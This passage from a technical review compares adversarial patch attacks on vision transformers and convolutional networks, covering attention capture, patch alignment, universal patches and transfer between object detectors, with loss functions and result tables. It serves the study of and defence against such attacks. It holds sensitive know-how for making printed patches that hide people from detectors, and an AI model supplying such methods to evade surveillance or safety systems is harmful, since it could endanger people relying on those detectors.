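aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The new content of token i is the average of all the values, weighted by aᵢⱼ. Two tokens in opposite corners of the image can therefore affect each other within a single layer.

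Because softmax uses an exponential, one token can receive most of the attention weight. Suppose all 196 tokens start with the same score, so each has a weight of 0.5%. If a patch covers one token and raises its score by 8, that token's weight becomes e⁸ / (e⁸ + 195), or about 94%. The other 195 tokens share the remaining 6%, even though the patch covers only 0.5% of the image.

A patch can't increase its own weight in the pooling step of a network like ResNet-50, which gives every grid cell the same fixed weight. Yu and colleagues found that the patch has to produce unusually strong features there instead. But a real transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads (sets of queries, keys and values), so drawing one head's attention to the patch may not change the answer.

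### Faint noise and full-strength patches

Early studies found that vision transformers resist faint noise over the whole image better than convolutional networks do. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. When the noise could change each pixel by up to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, DeiT-S classified 53.7% of images correctly, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50.

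The researchers then confined the changes to a single token and gradually allowed larger ones. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Largest change to a pixel value | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.2% | 66.8% |
| 32/255 | 35.2% | 45.8% |
| 128/255 | 24.6% | 14.5% |
| No limit | 24.0% | 6.3% |

The transformer did better against weak changes and worse against strong ones. The results also depended on how concentrated the changes were. When the attack altered 0.5% of the image's pixels, all within one token, accuracy was 7.9% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. When it could alter the same number of pixels anywhere in the image, accuracy was 3.6% for DeiT-S and 0.2% for ResNet-50. An adversarial patch is both strong and concentrated, so resistance to faint noise is a poor guide to resistance to patches.

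### One token on one image

Three other studies also tested patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the size of one token: *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021), *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) and *Give Me Your Attention*. In all four studies, the attacker made a new patch for each image, so these patches are not universal. The table again gives the accuracy under attack.

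| Study | Position of the patch | Same training? | ResNet-50 | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | average over positions | yes | 69.4% | DeiT-S 38.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | an influential square | no | 24.0% | DeiT-S 6.3% |
| *Give Me Your Attention* | top left corner | no | 49.0% | ViT-B 0.1%, DeiT-B 13.1% |
| Croce and Hein | best of many | no | 1.2% | DeiT-S 0.0%, XCiT-S 4.1% |

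The first row counts only images that both networks classified correctly without a patch.

ResNet-50 did better than every transformer except XCiT-S, which includes convolutions. But ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 69.4% to 1.2% for patches of the same size, so the attack method and the choice of position matter at least as much as the architecture. Croce and Hein briefly tried 365 positions on each image, then continued optimising the patch at the most promising fifth of them. Both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S misclassified almost every image under this attack, with a difference of 12 images out of 1,000 between them.

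The gap was also small for the largest networks that Fu and colleagues tested. With the ordinary classification loss, accuracy under attack was 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Adding a loss term that increases the model's attention to the patch lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0%. Their statement that transformers are "consistently" less robust holds in their results, but only narrowly for this pair.

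Gu and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S. The two networks had similar accuracy on clean images (78.8% for ResNet-50 and 79.9% for DeiT-S). A patch on one token fooled ResNet-50 on 30.6% of images and DeiT-S on 61.5%. With patches on two tokens, the rates rose to 59.3% for ResNet-50 and 95.4% for DeiT-S.

The transformer was easier to fool with adversarial patterns but less sensitive to ordinary damage. Gu and colleagues also applied ordinary corruptions, such as noise, to randomly chosen squares. Corrupting four of the 196 squares this way hardly affected either network, whereas adversarial patterns on four squares fooled ResNet-50 on 87.2% of images and DeiT-S on all of them. When 96 squares had ordinary corruption, ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2% of images and DeiT-S only 7.4%.

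### Does the patch work by capturing attention?

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. A transformer can give corrupted squares little weight, but an attacker can design a square that receives a lot of weight. Part of their evidence is that the patch accounts for a larger share of the gradient in DeiT-S than in ResNet-50. This is weak evidence because a gradient doesn't measure how much a region contributes to the answer.

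Two other experiments are more convincing. Gu and colleagues tested MLP-Mixer, which divides the image into the same kind of squares but has no attention. A one-token patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, almost the same rate as for ResNet-50. They also divided every attention score in the transformers by a number T greater than 1 before the softmax, which made the transformers more resistant to patches and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean images. In the worked example, T = 2 reduces the patch's advantage from 8 to 4 and its weight from 94% to 22%.

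*Give Me Your Attention* gives one reason standard attacks may not fully exploit this weakness. A patch can affect the output through its token's value or through the attention weights. When softmax already gives nearly all the weight to a few tokens, a small change in an attention score barely changes the weights. The gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than that through the values, so an ordinary attack mostly changes the values.

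The remedy, called Attention-Fool, adds a term based on the scores before softmax. For a patch on token p, the attacker maximises the average score that all n queries give to its key:

(1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢₚ

The full attack rescales the queries and keys to make different heads comparable, then combines the extra loss term across heads and layers using a smooth maximum, so the optimisation can concentrate on the heads that are easiest to influence. With a basic optimiser, a version aimed at the class token's query lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. With a better optimiser, the ordinary loss alone lowered accuracy to 3.1%, and adding the extra term lowered it to 0.1%. An 8 × 8 pixel patch, a quarter of a token, still reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 50.1%.

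Attacks may not need to target attention explicitly. With the patch in the top left corner, Attention-Fool reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 13.1% at best. Croce and Hein reduced it to 0% in the same position with a stronger optimiser and no attention term. Some of the robustness reported in earlier studies was evidently due to weak attacks.

Placing the patch in a corner also exaggerates the gap between convolutional networks and transformers. Moving it to the centre cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B's stayed close to zero. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern, which persisted on ResNets even when the main object in the photograph was in a corner. They suggest that central pixels affect more of a convolutional network's later features. In a transformer, every token can interact with every other from the first layer.

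### The alignment problem

Most of these patches exactly covered a square of the token grid. An attacker with a printed sticker can't arrange this alignment. With squares 16 pixels wide, a patch can sit in 16 × 16 = 256 positions relative to the grid, and only one is perfectly aligned.

Gu and colleagues tested the effect by moving finished patches. The table gives the share of images that the patches still fooled.

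| Network | Original position | Moved 1 pixel sideways | Moved 16 pixels sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| DeiT-S | 61.5% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| DeiT-Ti | 63.3% | 2.5% | 29.2% |

(The paper doesn't make clear which of its two shift directions is horizontal, but the results for both are similar.)

Moving a patch by one pixel nearly eliminates its effect on a transformer. Moving it by exactly one token preserves some of the effect, but 8.4% is too low to justify the paper's description of "highly effective".

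The ResNet patches failed as well, so this fragility isn't specific to transformers. The attacker had optimised every patch for one position, and Karmon and colleagues had already found the same problem with such patches on a convolutional network. A better test of alignment is to optimise the patch for an unaligned position from the start. When Gu and colleagues did this with random positions, the patch fooled DeiT-S on 47.9% of images. Misalignment alone therefore lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points, and Gu and colleagues report that transformers remained more vulnerable than ResNets.

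Croce and Hein's stronger attack removed even that difference. Aligned and unaligned patches both reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to zero. On XCiT-S, unaligned patches worked slightly better, leaving 4.9% accuracy compared with 6.7% for aligned ones.

A larger patch avoids part of the problem, because any square patch at least 31 pixels wide covers at least one whole token, wherever it lies. But the part of the pattern that falls on that token depends on the patch's position, so the attacker needs a pattern that works at all 256 alignments. The natural solution is to place the patch randomly during training, as Pavlitskaya and colleagues did with their detector patches.

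### Universal patches on transformers

Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, made universal, targeted patches by training a small generator network to turn random numbers into a patch, instead of adjusting the pixels directly. The table gives the share of images that the transformer assigned to the target class.

| Patch size | Share of image | Whole ViT tokens covered, at least | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-B |
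|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 4.6% | 4 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 9 | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 × 80 | 12.8% | 16 | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

The attack is much harder when one patch must work across images and produce a chosen class. In Gu and colleagues' test, patterns on four tokens fooled DeiT-S every time, but each was made for a single image and any wrong answer counted. Shao's smallest universal patch always covers at least four whole tokens, yet it made ViT-B predict the target class on only 6.7% of images.

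Shao's study did not include a convolutional network for comparison. Its larger patches are about the size that Brown and colleagues needed to fool convolutional networks, but the networks and tests in the two studies differ too much to show which type is easier to fool.

Swin-B, the easiest target here, is a transformer that limits attention to small windows and shifts those windows between layers. Gu and colleagues had found Swin transformers about as resistant as convolutional networks to a one-token patch made for a single image. They suggested that one patch can't easily capture attention across several windows. Shao attributes the opposite result to Swin's greater use of low-level features. A network's resistance to patches made for one image may not predict its resistance to universal patches.

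Shao also printed patches for ViT-B and photographed them beside objects indoors and outdoors. The published photographs include successes with tilted and bent patches, but the paper gives no success rate. It also doesn't compare the generator with direct pixel optimisation for patches placed at random positions. Cools and colleagues used direct optimisation for their 2025 patches, which also fooled transformers at random positions but were much larger.

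An attacker can also train a universal patch to capture a model's attention. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes such a patch against models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Training places the patch at random and compares the model's attention with and without it. The loss rewards extra attention from the action-related words to the patch and penalises extra attention to the rest of the image. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence for vision transformers, likewise treats captured attention as the main way patches cause errors.

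A recent test by Kumar and Agarwal mainly measures how well patches made for convolutional networks transfer to transformers. The ten universal patches they tested, all made for convolutional networks, lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points on ViT-B and on a small Swin transformer, far less than on ResNet-50. Patches made for the transformers themselves might have done much more damage.

### Architecture or training?

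Transformers and convolutional networks usually differ in training as well as design. To examine how much this matters, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S to almost identical accuracy, then attacked each with up to four textured patches covering at most 10% of the image. The attack takes textures from a ready-made dictionary and fits them to each image, so it isn't universal.

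The apparent advantage of DeiT-S, a transformer, over ResNet-50 against patches came from its training. With the usual training for each network, DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy under attack and ResNet-50 had 19.7%. The DeiT recipe includes CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another and so trains the network on images that contain foreign patches. Adding CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, and adding random distortions as well raised it to 52.4%. With ten patches, this last ResNet-50 still led DeiT-S by 5.6 points.

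The opposite result from Gu and colleagues needs a different explanation, because their ResNet-50 was already trained with the DeiT recipe. The reason may be that Gu and colleagues optimised every pixel of a token freely, while Bai and colleagues' attack used textures from a fixed set. Fu and colleagues' experiments suggest that transformers are most vulnerable when an attacker fully controls a few tokens.

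Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, can change the ranking again. Croce and Hein tested networks trained against faint whole-image noise. Accuracy under their one-token attack was 21.4% for DeiT-S, 14.5% for ResNet-50 and 21.9% for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. Fu and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed the gap between DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18, but ResNet-18 stayed slightly ahead. Against a one-token patch, DeiT-Ti's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 22.5% and ResNet-18's from 12.7% to 23.5%.

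Croce and Hein also gave ResNet-50 a different type of convolution and a first layer that divides the image into separate squares. After adversarial training, these changes raised accuracy against faint noise from 36.7% to 44.0%, but accuracy against patches only from 16.3% to 17.1%, a difference too small to be meaningful on 1,000 images. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) used similar changes to make convolutional networks match transformers on images unlike their training data. Those gains may not extend to patches either.

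Training can greatly affect a classifier's resistance to patches even when the architecture stays the same. Cools and colleagues used universal patches to attack four versions of ViT-B/16 with different pretraining. The patches succeeded least often, 40.0% of the time, on the version pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k dataset, compared with 66.4% on the version pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. They succeeded most often on DINO, which learned without labels. The researchers conclude that more pretraining data improves resistance, but they have only one direct comparison, and the patches were trained for different numbers of steps. The rate for DINOv3 may also overstate the attack's effect, because this classifier missed 31% of people in images without a patch.

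Comparisons of more recent networks don't show a large difference between the two families. *DiffPAD* (2024) found ConvNeXt somewhat more robust than Swin-V2 when neither had a defence. One of the attacks, GDPA, reduced accuracy by 6.8% on ConvNeXt and 7.7% on Swin-V2.

### Detectors with attention

*Give Me Your Attention* provides the strongest evidence that capturing attention can disable a detector. It reduced DETR's mAP to about 2 with a remote patch that covered less than 0.64% of the image and was optimised separately for each image. DETR uses a convolutional network to extract features and a transformer to find objects in them. In the version with a ResNet-101, an ordinary loss reduced mAP only from 54.4 to 31.8. The drop to about 2 came from drawing attention to the patch in the first transformer layer, even when the loss did not use the detector's output.

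The version with the smaller ResNet-50 was much more resistant. Its mAP fell from 53.0 to 34.9 with the ordinary loss, 29.5 with the attention loss, and 21.0 with both. The study has no purely convolutional detector for comparison, so it doesn't show whether DETR is more vulnerable to the attack than YOLO.

Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each token collects information from a few sampled positions instead of the whole image. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that attacks on ordinary attention don't carry over to this design, and describes an attack that uses two patches instead. The first patch redirects the sampling of nearby tokens towards the second, which contains the adversarial pattern.

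However, deformable attention doesn't protect a detector against patches in general. Zheng and colleagues made universal person patches separately for each detector, and the patches did more damage to Deformable DETR than to YOLOv2, YOLOv5 or YOLOv7. This is the most direct comparison of universal patches on transformer and convolutional detectors. But the difference in damage between YOLOv2 and YOLOv7, which are both convolutional, was more than twice as large as the difference between YOLOv2 and Deformable DETR.

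## Does a patch work on models and data it was not made for?

A patch usually loses much of its effect on a model it was not made for, but the size of the loss varies greatly between tests. This matters to any attacker who has to make the patch using a surrogate model instead of the target itself. The target may belong to the same family as the surrogate, have a different architecture, or do a different task, as when a patch made for a classifier is used against a detector. The patch also has to work on images unlike those used to make it.

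Covering an object lowers a model's accuracy even when the covering is not adversarial, so Shrestha and colleagues also test each target model with an unoptimised object the same size as the patch. Only the drop in accuracy beyond the one this control causes is evidence that the patch transfers.

### Shared features, different heads

Networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn similar features, because the same textures and shapes help them tell objects apart. A patch that disrupts those features can affect several networks. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained new copies of four detectors from scratch, which changed the weights but not the architecture. A patch made on the public YOLOv2 lowered average precision for people to 10.7 on that network and 7.5 on the new copy, while a grey patch left it at 48.0 and 47.1. The YOLOv2 patch clearly didn't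 depend on one set of weights. A patch made on YOLOv3 was less effective on the new copy, where average precision was 36.1, compared with 17.8 on the original.

Bayer and colleagues likewise suggest that a patch may transfer better when the surrogate's internal activations resemble the target's. They tested their patches on 21 detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12.

A patch fails to transfer when it exploits something that the target model lacks. Detectors differ in their training losses and in their heads, the final layers that turn features into boxes and classes. A patch optimised to lower YOLOv2's objectness scores is not optimised against Faster R-CNN's second stage, which classifies each proposal separately. Models also resize images differently, which changes the patch's size and its alignment with the network's grid.

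### Ten patches and 127 classifiers

The usual way to improve transfer is to optimise one patch on several surrogates at once. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, did this with three older classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. They look for the patch δ that gives

min_δ E[ Σₘ Σⱼ L(xⱼ ⊕ Aδ, y_t; θₘ) ]

Here A is a random rotation and shift, ⊕ pastes the patch into training photograph xⱼ, and θₘ is the weights of surrogate m. The loss L is low when that surrogate predicts the target class y_t. The gradient sums over all the surrogates, so a patch detail that lowers the loss on one surrogate but raises it on the others tends to disappear.

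The researchers made ten patches, each for a different target class, using 20 training photographs per patch. Each patch measures 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. The researchers tested the patches on 127 classifiers, using 5,000 other photographs. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the ten patches.

| Classifier | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target is the top answer | Target is in the top five |
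|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (surrogate) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-18 (surrogate) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| AlexNet (surrogate) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 50.4% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

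On the unseen networks, the patches often cause an error but rarely the intended one. GoogLeNet ranks the target among its five most likely answers in a third of images, so the patches do carry some evidence for the target, but seldom enough to make it the top answer. Requiring a specific wrong answer also makes transfer hard for detectors. The patch that makes them label cars as buses worked far less often on models outside its training group.

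Random patches lowered accuracy less than the optimised ones, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the whole drop. Three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 gave the target class in at most 0.5% of images, compared with 7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Kumar and Agarwal tested with the same patches. However, the three versions still lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy.

In Pintor and colleagues' detailed comparison, two of the three networks trained on extra data did best, losing 6 and 9 points. The third lost 23, about as much as GoogLeNet, so their report that networks trained on extra data did best does not hold for all three.

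The evidence is mixed on whether patches transfer better to networks in the same family as a surrogate. In the detailed comparison, accuracy on the most affected unseen network fell from 56.6% to 19.1%. Judging by its accuracy on clean images, this network may be a modified AlexNet, which would make it a close relative of a surrogate. But in Kumar and Agarwal's test, the targeted success rate was lower on ResNet-50, a relative of the surrogate ResNet-18, than on VGG-16 (12%).

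The patches had almost no effect on the two transformers in that test. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues train a single universal patch to work on both transformers and convolutional networks that label every pixel of a street scene.

### From classifiers to detectors

Kumar and Agarwal also pasted the ten classifier patches into COCO photographs and ran five detectors on them. The table gives the mAP.

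| Detector | No patch | Patch | Patch and image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

Every detector lost between 8% and 9% of its mAP from the patch alone. Such similar losses on such different detectors would be expected if the patches mostly covered objects or added the same few false boxes. Two of the patches' targets, bananas and cups, are also COCO classes, so a detector that recognised the target in the patch would report an extra object. The study did not test a blank patch, which could have separated these effects from a real attack.

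Kumar and Agarwal take the much larger drops in the last column as evidence that the combination of patch and noise transfers to detectors. But they don't give the mAP for noise without a patch. Noise by itself makes objects harder to detect and could account for most of the difference.

### From one detector to another

Patches optimised on a detector transfer much better to other detectors. Wu and colleagues made theirs on 10,000 COCO photographs of people, using the loss

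E[ Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)² ]

where Sᵢ is the raw score of candidate box i, and a positive score means that the box contains an object or person. The loss ignores any box that already scores below −1, so the optimisation concentrates on boxes that the detector might still report. For an ensemble, they add up this loss over several detectors.

The researchers tested two versions of Faster R-CNN. C4 detects objects using features at a single resolution, while FPN uses features at several. The table gives the average precision for detecting people with digitally inserted patches.

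| Patch | Faster R-CNN (C4) | Faster R-CNN (FPN) | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Made on C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Made on FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Made on YOLOv2 and FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |

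The grey patch alone causes more than half of many of these drops. The YOLOv2 patch still lowered precision on both versions of Faster R-CNN by 25 to 29 points more than the grey patch did. It was also slightly more effective there than the patches made on those two networks, so a good surrogate can matter more than access to the target.

Making a patch on an ensemble of detectors didn't reliably make it more effective. YOLOv3, which neither patch was made on, scored 39.0 with the patch made on YOLOv2 and FPN, and 18.1 with the patch made on YOLOv2 alone. When YOLOv3 was added to the ensemble, it still scored 29.8. A patch has a limited number of pixels, and a compromise between several detectors can work less well than a pattern that happens to transfer.

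Wu and colleagues then printed posters of ten patches and controls and photographed people holding them in 15 places, from two distances and at two heights. The YOLOv2 poster was again the strongest by average precision. It performed poorly when held upside down, which is good evidence that the specific pattern matters. The FPN detector had lost three quarters of its precision in the digital test but degraded only slightly against the posters, so strong digital transfer to a detector doesn't guarantee that a printed patch will fool it. FCOS was the easiest detector to fool, although the researchers had never trained a patch on it or on any other detector without anchors.

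### Varying a single surrogate

An attacker may have only one suitable detector. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, treat this as the familiar problem of overfitting. A network trained on too few photographs learns their quirks, and a patch trained on one detector learns that detector's quirks. They cite a standard bound on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data:

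gap ≤ √( (log c + log(1/σ)) / N )

Here N is the number of training samples, c measures the complexity of what is learned, and the bound holds with probability 1 − σ. For a patch, the samples include detectors as well as images. T-SEA imitates a larger N by varying the images and the detector, and a smaller c by hiding parts of the patch:

- It flips, crops, rotates and recolours the training images slightly.
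- It perturbs the detector's residual blocks, the units that add a correction F(z) to their input z. Half the time a block works normally, and otherwise the computer multiplies F(z) by a random number between 0 and 2. The patch thus meets a slightly different network at each step.
- In 90% of cases, it covers a random square of the patch with grey, up to 16% of the area, so that the effect can't depend on one spot.

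The bound is only an analogy here, because it assumes independent samples, and variants of one network have most of their weaknesses in common.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also made two small changes to Thys's method, their starting point, by lowering the learning rate more gradually and using a smaller patch during training. The table gives results on INRIA for patches made on YOLOv2, with each detector's score on clean images set to 100.

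| Patch | YOLOv2 (surrogate) | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average of seven unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 67.8 | 81.9 | 61.8 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Thys's method | 5.7 | 43.4 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 36.5 |
| With the two small changes | 3.6 | 9.8 | 29.7 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| Full T-SEA | 1.7 | 6.9 | 16.4 | 20.6 | 9.2 |

The two small changes produced nearly three quarters of the improvement on unseen detectors. In a separate test on YOLOv5, the researchers added each of the three variations alone, and hiding parts of the patch helped most. But the starting figures in that test are identical to those for Thys's unmodified method, so the combined gain probably includes the effect of the two small changes.

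The choice of surrogate mattered at least as much as the method. With T-SEA, unseen detectors' average score under attack ranged from 9.2 for patches made on YOLOv2 to 47.9 for patches made on the small network YOLOv3-tiny. Thys's older method, applied to Faster R-CNN, lowered the average to 26.8, a stronger result than T-SEA's 40.3 with YOLOv3.

T-SEA has done less well in other teams' tests. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested previously published patches, all made on YOLOv2, on computer-generated people seen from above. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA's patch succeeded in 22.9% of cases and Thys's in 25.7%, compared with 5.9% for plain grey. YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still found at least 92% of people wearing either patch. The unusual camera angle may have favoured the detectors, but it is closer to a surveillance camera's view than INRIA's photographs are.

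### Why transfer can work better in one direction

AdvSerial's own pattern is an adversarial texture for clothing that covers about 85% of the body. The success rates below come from its test of how well the texture transfers between detectors.

| Texture made on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO detectors | 74.10% to 74.67% |
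| YOLO detectors | Deformable DETR | 16.19% to 61.90% |

The lowest rate on Faster R-CNN means no transfer, since a plain white pattern succeeded in about 5% of cases in the comparison with other methods. But in that same comparison, the texture made on YOLOv2 succeeded on Faster R-CNN in 77% to 80% of cases at most of the IoU thresholds tried, which contradicts the 29.90% in the transfer test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its figures for Faster R-CNN are unreliable.

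Huang, Ren and colleagues attribute the weak transfer between architectures, and the fact that it works better in one direction, to mismatched heads and training objectives. A mismatch can explain weak transfer, but it can't by itself explain the difference between directions, because the mismatch between YOLO and Deformable DETR is the same both ways.

Some property of the surrogate or the target must cause the asymmetry. Some detectors may be easier to fool, whatever the patch. Plain white clothing hid people from YOLOv2 about three times as often as from Faster R-CNN. This explanation fits Deformable DETR less well, since patches made directly on it are very effective in other tests. Deformable DETR may instead be a good surrogate. It extracts features with an ordinary convolutional network, so a patch that disrupts those features could also affect YOLO, while a patch made on YOLO is not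 optimized to exploit attention. No experiment in the study distinguishes between these explanations.

Earlier results don't show that patches consistently transfer better in one direction between YOLO and Faster R-CNN either. Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN and that the reverse is "not very effective". But measured against their grey control, transfer between YOLOv2 and the FPN version of Faster R-CNN was nearly symmetrical. The FPN patch lowered precision on YOLOv2 by 25 points more than grey did, and the YOLOv2 patch lowered it on FPN by 29 points more. Only the patch made on the C4 version transferred clearly worse to YOLO than the YOLO patches did to C4. In T-SEA's tests, transfer was stronger from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv3. A patch made on Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 with 4.1% of its clean score, while one made on YOLOv3 left Faster R-CNN with 37.6%.

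### TriPatch and AdvAD

Two methods published in April 2026 aim specifically at transfer. TriPatch, from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, attacks several steps of detection at once, so that one step can't make up for errors in another. It minimises

L = λ_det · L_det + λ_iou · L_iou + λ_nms · L_nms + λ_app · L_app

- L_det is the average confidence of the "person" boxes.
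- L_iou is their overlap with the real person, weighted by confidence, so it falls when the boxes move off target.
- L_nms penalises pairs of confident boxes that overlap by more than the limit for non-maximum suppression.
- L_app keeps the patch's brightness moderate and its colours smooth.

The paper presents L_nms as a way to make non-maximum suppression delete more boxes. Minimising it tends to do the opposite, because non-maximum suppression is more likely to keep boxes that overlap less. The term can still help by lowering the boxes' confidence, or lower mAP by adding false boxes, but it doesn't obviously help to hide anyone.

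TriPatch's reported advantage over other methods comes from testing each patch on the detector used to make it, so it doesn't show better transfer. On YOLOv5, TriPatch left 6.2% of the clean score, compared with 8.8% for T-SEA and 13.4% for Thys's method. The T-SEA paper reports 1.4% for its own method on YOLOv5. On Faster R-CNN, it reports 3.1%, while the TriPatch paper reports 31.2% for T-SEA. The training settings differed, so the TriPatch comparison may understate what T-SEA can do.

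The paper tests TriPatch on unseen detectors, but its table and text are inconsistent about which axis shows the target. According to the table's labels, a patch made on YOLOv2 leaves Faster R-CNN with 1.2% of its clean score on INRIA, which would be near-total transfer. According to the text, the figure is 44.3%. The text's figure is more plausible, because the text's reading makes Faster R-CNN the hardest detector to fool with nearly every patch, and T-SEA also found it harder to fool than most. If that reading is right, TriPatch transfers from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN much less well than T-SEA did in its own tests.

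AdvAD is an ensemble attack on detectors for self-driving cars by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. It gives each surrogate's loss Lₘ an adjustable weight αₘ:

p̂ = arg minₚ Σₘ αₘ · Lₘ(x, p)

After each step, the weights change by

αₘ ← αₘ − η · ∂L/∂αₘ

and the computer then rescales them. For the weighted sum above, ∂L/∂αₘ is just Lₘ, so the weight falls fastest for the detector with the largest loss. This stops one detector from dominating, as the researchers intended, but it also shifts effort away from whichever detector the patch fools least. In practice the rule made little difference. Without it, mAP rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

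The surrogates were YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so SSD was the only unseen detector of the three in the main test. The table gives SSD's mAP.

| Patch | Surrogates | SSD on COCO | SSD on VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | none | 56.89 | 49.30 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 40.06 | 32.78 |
| Thys's method | YOLOv5 | 37.47 | 28.84 |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 32.08 | 26.31 |

AdvAD beats the best older method by 5.4 points on COCO and 2.5 on VOC. This may be entirely because it used two surrogates while the others used one. On SSD, removing the classification part of AdvAD's loss made the attack stronger, lowering mAP further to 30.29.

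Zhu and colleagues also changed which detectors they used as surrogates.

| Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 (unseen) | 21.00 |
| Faster R-CNN, SSD | 28.15 (unseen) | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 (unseen) |
| All three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

The patch made without YOLOv5 fooled that detector better than one of the patches made with it. As in Wu and colleagues' tests, the combination of surrogate models used to make a patch can matter more than whether the target model is among them.

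### New photographs and new objects

A patch can weaken as much on new images as on a new detector. Huang, Chen and colleagues made a T-SEA patch with INRIA photographs and YOLOv5, then tested it on people in COCO and in security camera footage. Scores in the table are again scaled so that clean images score 100.

| Test images | YOLOv5 (surrogate) | Unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 1.4 | 19.6 |
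| COCO | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Security cameras | 38.7 | 19.9 |

Access to the target detector helped the patch greatly on INRIA but added less than two points on COCO. On the security footage, the patch did better on detectors that weren't used to train it. Training may have fitted the patch to how YOLOv5 responds to INRIA's full-length pedestrians. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that a poster patch trained on INRIA had a high success rate on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors than the one trained on COCO.

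The target model may also have been trained on different data than the patch. Wu and colleagues tested patches trained on COCO images against detectors trained on VOC. The patches still worked, and the VOC detectors were easier to fool than the COCO ones. DPatch lost more of its effect when Liu and colleagues trained it on COCO images and tested it on VOC detectors.

A patch made to hide people can also hide other things. On VOC, Wu and colleagues' person patch lowered average precision for televisions from 75.4 to 12.4, while a grey patch lowered it only to 61.8. The person patch also hid buses and horses better than the patches trained for those classes did. The horse patch hid horses less well than plain grey did, leaving average precision at 27.9 rather than 22.7. The researchers suggest that the person patch generalises because people appear alongside most other objects. It may also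 have been better trained, because COCO has far more photographs of people than of horses or buses.

### DPatch and the person patch: a conflict over transfer

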